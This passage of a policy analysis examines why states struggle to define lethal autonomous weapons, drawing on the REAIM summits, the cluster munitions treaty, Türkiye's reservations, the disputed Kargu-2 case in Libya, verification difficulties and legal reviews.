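The REAIM summits are a useful comparison because they have no consensus rule. The host government drafts a document, and each state decides whether to endorse it. No state can veto the document, so any reluctance to endorse it must have another cause.

About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023. It called for human oversight of military AI and for people to remain responsible for decisions. The "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in September 2024 went a little further, asking for "appropriate human involvement" and for measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. About 60 states endorsed it too, including the United States but not China.

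The organisers postponed the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, from September 2025 to February 2026, as SIPRI notes. The summit's document affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed it, and the United States and China were among those that did not.

None of the documents settled what counts as AI or how much control a person must have, yet the United States endorsed the first two and declined the third. Since the definitions were missing every time, their absence can't explain why the United States changed its position. Nor can it explain why China changed its position between The Hague and Seoul.

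A better explanation is fear of losing ground to rivals. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma", according to BTW Media, in which states support responsible AI in principle but worry about what happens if their adversaries don't follow the same rules. American policy had also turned against international rules in general. In 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before, and warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China's reasons are harder to establish.

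Vague terms may even have helped in the early years. Sixty governments readily endorsed "appropriate human involvement", which a government can do without changing anything its army does. Endorsing would be harder if a later document specified which decisions a person has to make. A clear definition could give a hesitant state one more reason to refuse.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* concludes that middle powers should continue with REAIM without worrying too much about how far the United States and China take part. It concedes that this could make a broad international consensus less likely.

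### What happened with cluster munitions

Supporters of a treaty can point to the ban on cluster munitions, where states settled the definition during the negotiations. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In 2006 the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, where 46 of them committed themselves to banning, by the end of 2008, the cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", although they had not yet decided which ones those were.

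They worked it out largely through exclusions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, starts from a broad category: munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then exempts those that only release smoke or flares, for example. It also exempts a munition that meets all of the following conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
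- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each can detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself.
- Each can also deactivate itself electronically.

Governments argued about the exemptions until the final conference. The last exemption allowed Germany to keep its SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search the ground below for armoured vehicles. The negotiators thus treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a safeguard for civilians.

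The precedent suggests that a rough description of LAWS is enough to start with. Negotiators could take paragraph 25 as the broad category and then exempt specific weapons, such as ship defence guns that fire only at incoming missiles. Arguing about exemptions might also be more productive than arguing about the meaning of autonomy, because each government would have to name the weapons it wants to keep and explain why they are acceptable.

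But cluster munitions were easier for negotiators to describe. Anyone who opens a shell can count and weigh the submunitions. A drone's software and the mode its operator has selected may determine whether it chooses its own targets, and both can change without altering how the drone looks. The campaign against cluster munitions could also point to decades of civilian casualties, while states still dispute whether particular autonomous attacks took place.

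The precedent also offers little guidance on how to win over unwilling powers. Norway and its partners negotiated their treaty outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some of those Ukraine used.

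## What does the missing definition do to norms, verification and accountability?

The missing definition weakens norms the most, because governments can endorse the same rule and apply it to different weapons. It also makes violations harder to prove, although inspectors would struggle even with a perfect definition, since a drone's autonomy lies in its software. Accountability suffers less, because the general law of war applies to a weapon whatever anyone calls it. But if states adopted special rules for autonomous weapons, an accuser would have to show that a particular weapon fell under them.

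### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the weapons

If every government promised to keep autonomous weapons under human control, the promise would cover guns already mounted on warships under the Pentagon's definition, but probably nothing that exists under China's five traits. Neither government would be lying, and neither could easily show that the other had broken the promise. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), there is no accepted standard for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Researchers generally treat autonomy as a matter of degree, so any cut-off for full autonomy is partly a choice.

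Austria warned the preparatory meeting in September 2026 about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine international law, according to a United Nations transcript. One risk is that customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty, does not develop. It arises only when states generally follow the same practice because they believe the law requires it. A common practice is hard to find if one state applies a rule to its ship defences and another applies the same words to machines nobody has built.

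Paragraph 25 should reduce this problem, since states now have one description to cite. But a state can accept a text and still limit what it commits to, as Türkiye did on 4 September. A few hours before the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye said it would join the consensus on certain understandings, which a UN transcript records:

- The word "must" in the report refers only to duties that a state already has. Türkiye never joined Additional Protocol I, which contains many of the rules on attacks.
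- By accepting the wording, Türkiye does not acknowledge that it reflects settled customary law.
- Each state carries out legal reviews of weapons according to its own obligations.
- A weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier, including navigation and self-protection.
- No state has to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

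The understanding about mission parameters is partly a matter of definition, because "self-protection" could include firing at whatever attacks the weapon. The other understandings mostly concern the text's legal force, and even a precise description of the weapon would not remove them. Türkiye has an ordinary legal reason for caution, since it doesn't want to take on treaty obligations through a technical report. But if many states read the text this way, it will change very little about what their armies do.

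### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using machine vision. In March 2020, forces loyal to Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, wrote that convoys and retreating fighters had been "hunted down and remotely engaged". It attributed the attacks to larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to the operator.

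The panel had established much less than several news outlets suggested when they reported that robots might have hunted people autonomously for the first time. Its sentence joins the possible weapons with "or", so it doesn't make clear which weapon hit what. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel also did not say for certain that these weapons had killed anyone. The panel did mention "significant casualties", which a Verge article, reprinted in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took to mean casualties among Haftar's troops, but the sentence seems to refer to their Pantsir air-defence systems.

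The panel also did not show that any Kargu-2 had attacked without a link to its operator. A drone that can work without one may still have an operator watching through its camera. Aviation Week reported that the claim rested on a single confidential source. But in the panel's report, the footnote citing that source follows a later sentence about the jamming of Haftar's drones, and the sentence about autonomy has no footnote. The French defence site Theatrum Belli pointed out in *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* that the war and the pandemic had forced the panel to work mostly from a distance. It doubted that anyone could establish full autonomy without intercepting the drones' radio signals.

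*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (Al-Monitor, 2021) quotes Turkish military sources as saying that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 several times but had not let it select targets with AI. Ismail Demir, the head of Türkiye's defence industry agency, also denied an autonomous attack and said the procedure for giving the final order was clear, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. These officials had an obvious interest in denying it. The manufacturer, STM, had earlier had reason to make the drone seem autonomous, and advertised machine-learning software that could respond to vehicles and people.

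Experts who read the same report disagreed. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought it "heavily implies" an autonomous attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the drone could have been used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also noted that the battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

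They might have disagreed even if they had known exactly what happened. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), set out two possibilities. If the drones could carry out every step of a strike and distinguish between many kinds of target, they would fit most definitions of LAWS. If they only locked onto and tracked something in their camera's view, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. Its guess was that the drones' actual capabilities lay somewhere in between. The panel itself called the Kargu-2 both a LAWS and, in its table of embargo violations, a "loitering munition".

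Paragraph 25 would have settled part of this argument. If the Kargu-2 could select and destroy a vehicle without help, it would meet the paragraph's capability requirement even if someone had flown it manually that day. But if an officer had identified one particular convoy and sent the drones after it, the exclusion for a "specific group of targets" might apply, and investigators would need to know what the officer had ordered.

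The panel did hold Türkiye responsible for the drones, listing their transfer among the country's violations of the arms embargo. To do so, it had to establish only what the drones were and where they came from, not who or what chose their targets.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Arms inspectors have traditionally looked for things they can count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. Any trained expert could check the result. But no comparable test can detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens.

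Kallenborn (2025) explains in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one, and that autonomy may be just one of its settings. A simple autonomous weapon doesn't need rare materials or a large factory. Hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot targets by themselves.

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who works on arms control, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that armed forces would find it far too intrusive to let inspectors read their weapons' software. Even if they agreed, they could install a different version after the inspectors left. Türkiye's refusal to share source code suggests that Altmann was right to expect resistance.

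The definition of an autonomous weapon can make inspection easier or harder. If a rule depends on what a weapon can do, investigators can examine a captured drone without reconstructing any particular attack, but a software update may quickly change whether the rule covers that weapon. A rule based on design purpose, such as the one China proposed in August 2026, would require investigators to examine contracts, plans and test records, which the accused government usually controls. A rule based on actual use most directly addresses the harm people worry about, but it is probably the hardest to enforce because investigators must find out what the operator knew and ordered and whether the data link was working.

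Under paragraph 25, an investigator would need the drone to show that it could select targets, and evidence about the mission to show that nobody had already selected them.

Kallenborn proposes looking for evidence during and after combat instead of trying to inspect production. The clues could include:

- **Speed.** Sensors near the battlefield might record a weapon reacting faster than a person could.
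- **Numbers.** Hundreds of drones that adapt to events together are unlikely to have a separate operator each.
- **Missing receivers.** A wreck with no means of receiving remote commands would be strong evidence that the drone operated autonomously.
- **Chips.** The presence of an AI chip proves little, but Kallenborn thinks its absence would be strong evidence against autonomy.
- **Stored data.** Flight logs, images and video may show how the drone operated.

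Investigators would have plenty of material, since Russia and Ukraine have fielded more than a million drones and lose them in large numbers. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a swarm following pre-programmed GPS routes can resemble one that makes its own decisions. The chip test also looks weaker than Kallenborn suggests. The Phalanx works without modern AI, so investigators could infer little from a missing chip in similar weapons. A quick reaction shows that a machine controlled the timing, but a person may still have chosen the target.

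As an alternative to reading the software, Altmann proposed that armed forces keep secure records showing that a person had controlled each attack. Such records could show who made the decision, which a wreck usually can't. They would work only if armies kept them honestly and handed them over when asked. At the REAIM summit in February 2026, participants also discussed documenting decisions and building a shared database of incidents involving military AI, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*. Such a database might show that one type of drone keeps hitting the wrong objects, but only if somebody reports the incidents.

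*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers inspections of military factories and monitoring of the production of robots and their parts. Its proposals are for agreements on AI in general. They could detect a build-up of drones, but not whether the drones are later flown autonomously or by remote control. According to the paper, a lack of political will and the loss of privacy would probably be major obstacles to military inspections.

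Governments have become reluctant to accept inspections even for weapons that are easy to count. Uppsala University (2026) counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, even though both governments knew which weapons it covered. With a settled definition of LAWS, inspectors would know what they had to prove, but they would still need access to factories and drones' flight logs.

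### Which systems get a legal review

Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review new weapons whether or not they are autonomous, so a party can't avoid a review by arguing that a drone isn't a LAWS. The definition matters more for what reviewers examine. A state that classes the drone as autonomous has reason to test how it recognises targets and what it does when its surroundings change. If the state classes it as an ordinary guided missile, reviewers might check only the warhead and how accurately it hits the point someone has chosen.

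States also disagree about how far they are obliged to review weapons. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), objected to a phrase in the draft that introduced its safeguards as "in addition to" states' legal obligations. It pointed out that many states are already obliged to conduct reviews, and feared that the phrase would give the safeguards less weight than other parts of the text. The United States, like Türkiye, is not a party to the protocol, although the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy.

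Decision-support systems mostly fall outside this scheme because, as Sari notes, they don't apply force themselves. An army could install the same image-recognition program on an armed drone and on a computer at headquarters. The drone would attack the vehicles it recognises, while the computer would list them for an officer, who would approve each strike in a few seconds. Reviewers would examine the drone as an autonomous weapon. They might also examine the headquarters software, since Article 36 covers a new "means or method of warfare", but paragraph 25 gives them no reason to.

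The officer remains responsible for approving the strikes. But if special rules applied only to LAWS, an army could avoid them by keeping a person in the process whose approval had become a formality. UN members discussed targeting software in Geneva in June 2026, but in an informal exchange separate from the CCW talks. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first UN gathering on military AI and international security.

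### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States argue that IHL binds states and commanders whatever a weapon is called, and in the clearest cases they are right. A commander who sends a drone into a crowded market, knowing that it can't tell soldiers from shoppers, launches an unlawful attack under any definition. The state is responsible for what its forces do. The GGE's draft stated that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed that statement.

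Supporters of these weapons also make a humanitarian argument, which Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, summarised in a 2013 report that Rešlová excerpts. They would compare a machine with the people who would otherwise make the decision, and people in combat make many mistakes. If a machine complied with the law better than soldiers do, an army might have a duty to use it, and a blanket ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But nobody has yet shown that machines meet this standard in the places where civilians are most at risk.

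The German research institute GIGA argues that international humanitarian law cannot assign responsibility for an autonomous weapon's unlawful acts, because no single person sufficiently understands or controls its decisions. This claim is too broad, since the state still bears responsibility and a commander may be at fault for using a weapon they didn't understand. The argument is stronger for individual criminal trials, where prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. The programmer, the officer who set the target profile and the commander who launched the weapon might each have acted reasonably given what they knew.

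Existing law is also unclear about who must check a target, and when. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and establishing which person or object the attack will actually hit. The ICRC suggests that the operator must complete all four before launch, which Sari thinks is impossible if the weapon has yet to find its target. If lawyers disagree about who must do each check, a court can't easily decide who is accountable when one is missed. States could settle this by agreeing on how to interpret the existing rules, and might not need a new treaty.

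The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to military objects, for different reasons. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. Soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, and the weapon would have to recognise this. The ICRC also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire such weapons. For objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries troops. The bus may be a lawful target at launch but a civilian vehicle again by the time the weapon strikes, which is much less likely to happen with a tank.

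Such rules would make some violations easier to prove. Investigators who recovered a weapon with a target profile for human beings would not need to know what its commander expected to happen. The rules would also help designers, who could learn from the ban what not to build, whereas the legality of a strike under the general rules on attacks depends largely on its circumstances. But the ICRC's approach depends on a definition far more than Russia's does. A government accused of breaking the ban could answer that an operator had selected every person the weapon hit, so the weapon was not autonomous.

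In the Libyan case, whether an attack was lawful could depend on whether existing law or the ICRC's proposed rules applied. IHL generally allows attacks on retreating fighters unless they are wounded or surrendering, so if a Kargu-2 did find and strike a retreating fighter by itself, the attack may not have broken IHL. The ICRC's proposed ban would have made that attack unlawful even if the fighter was armed and unhurt, but the evidence the UN panel published would not have been enough to prove a violation.
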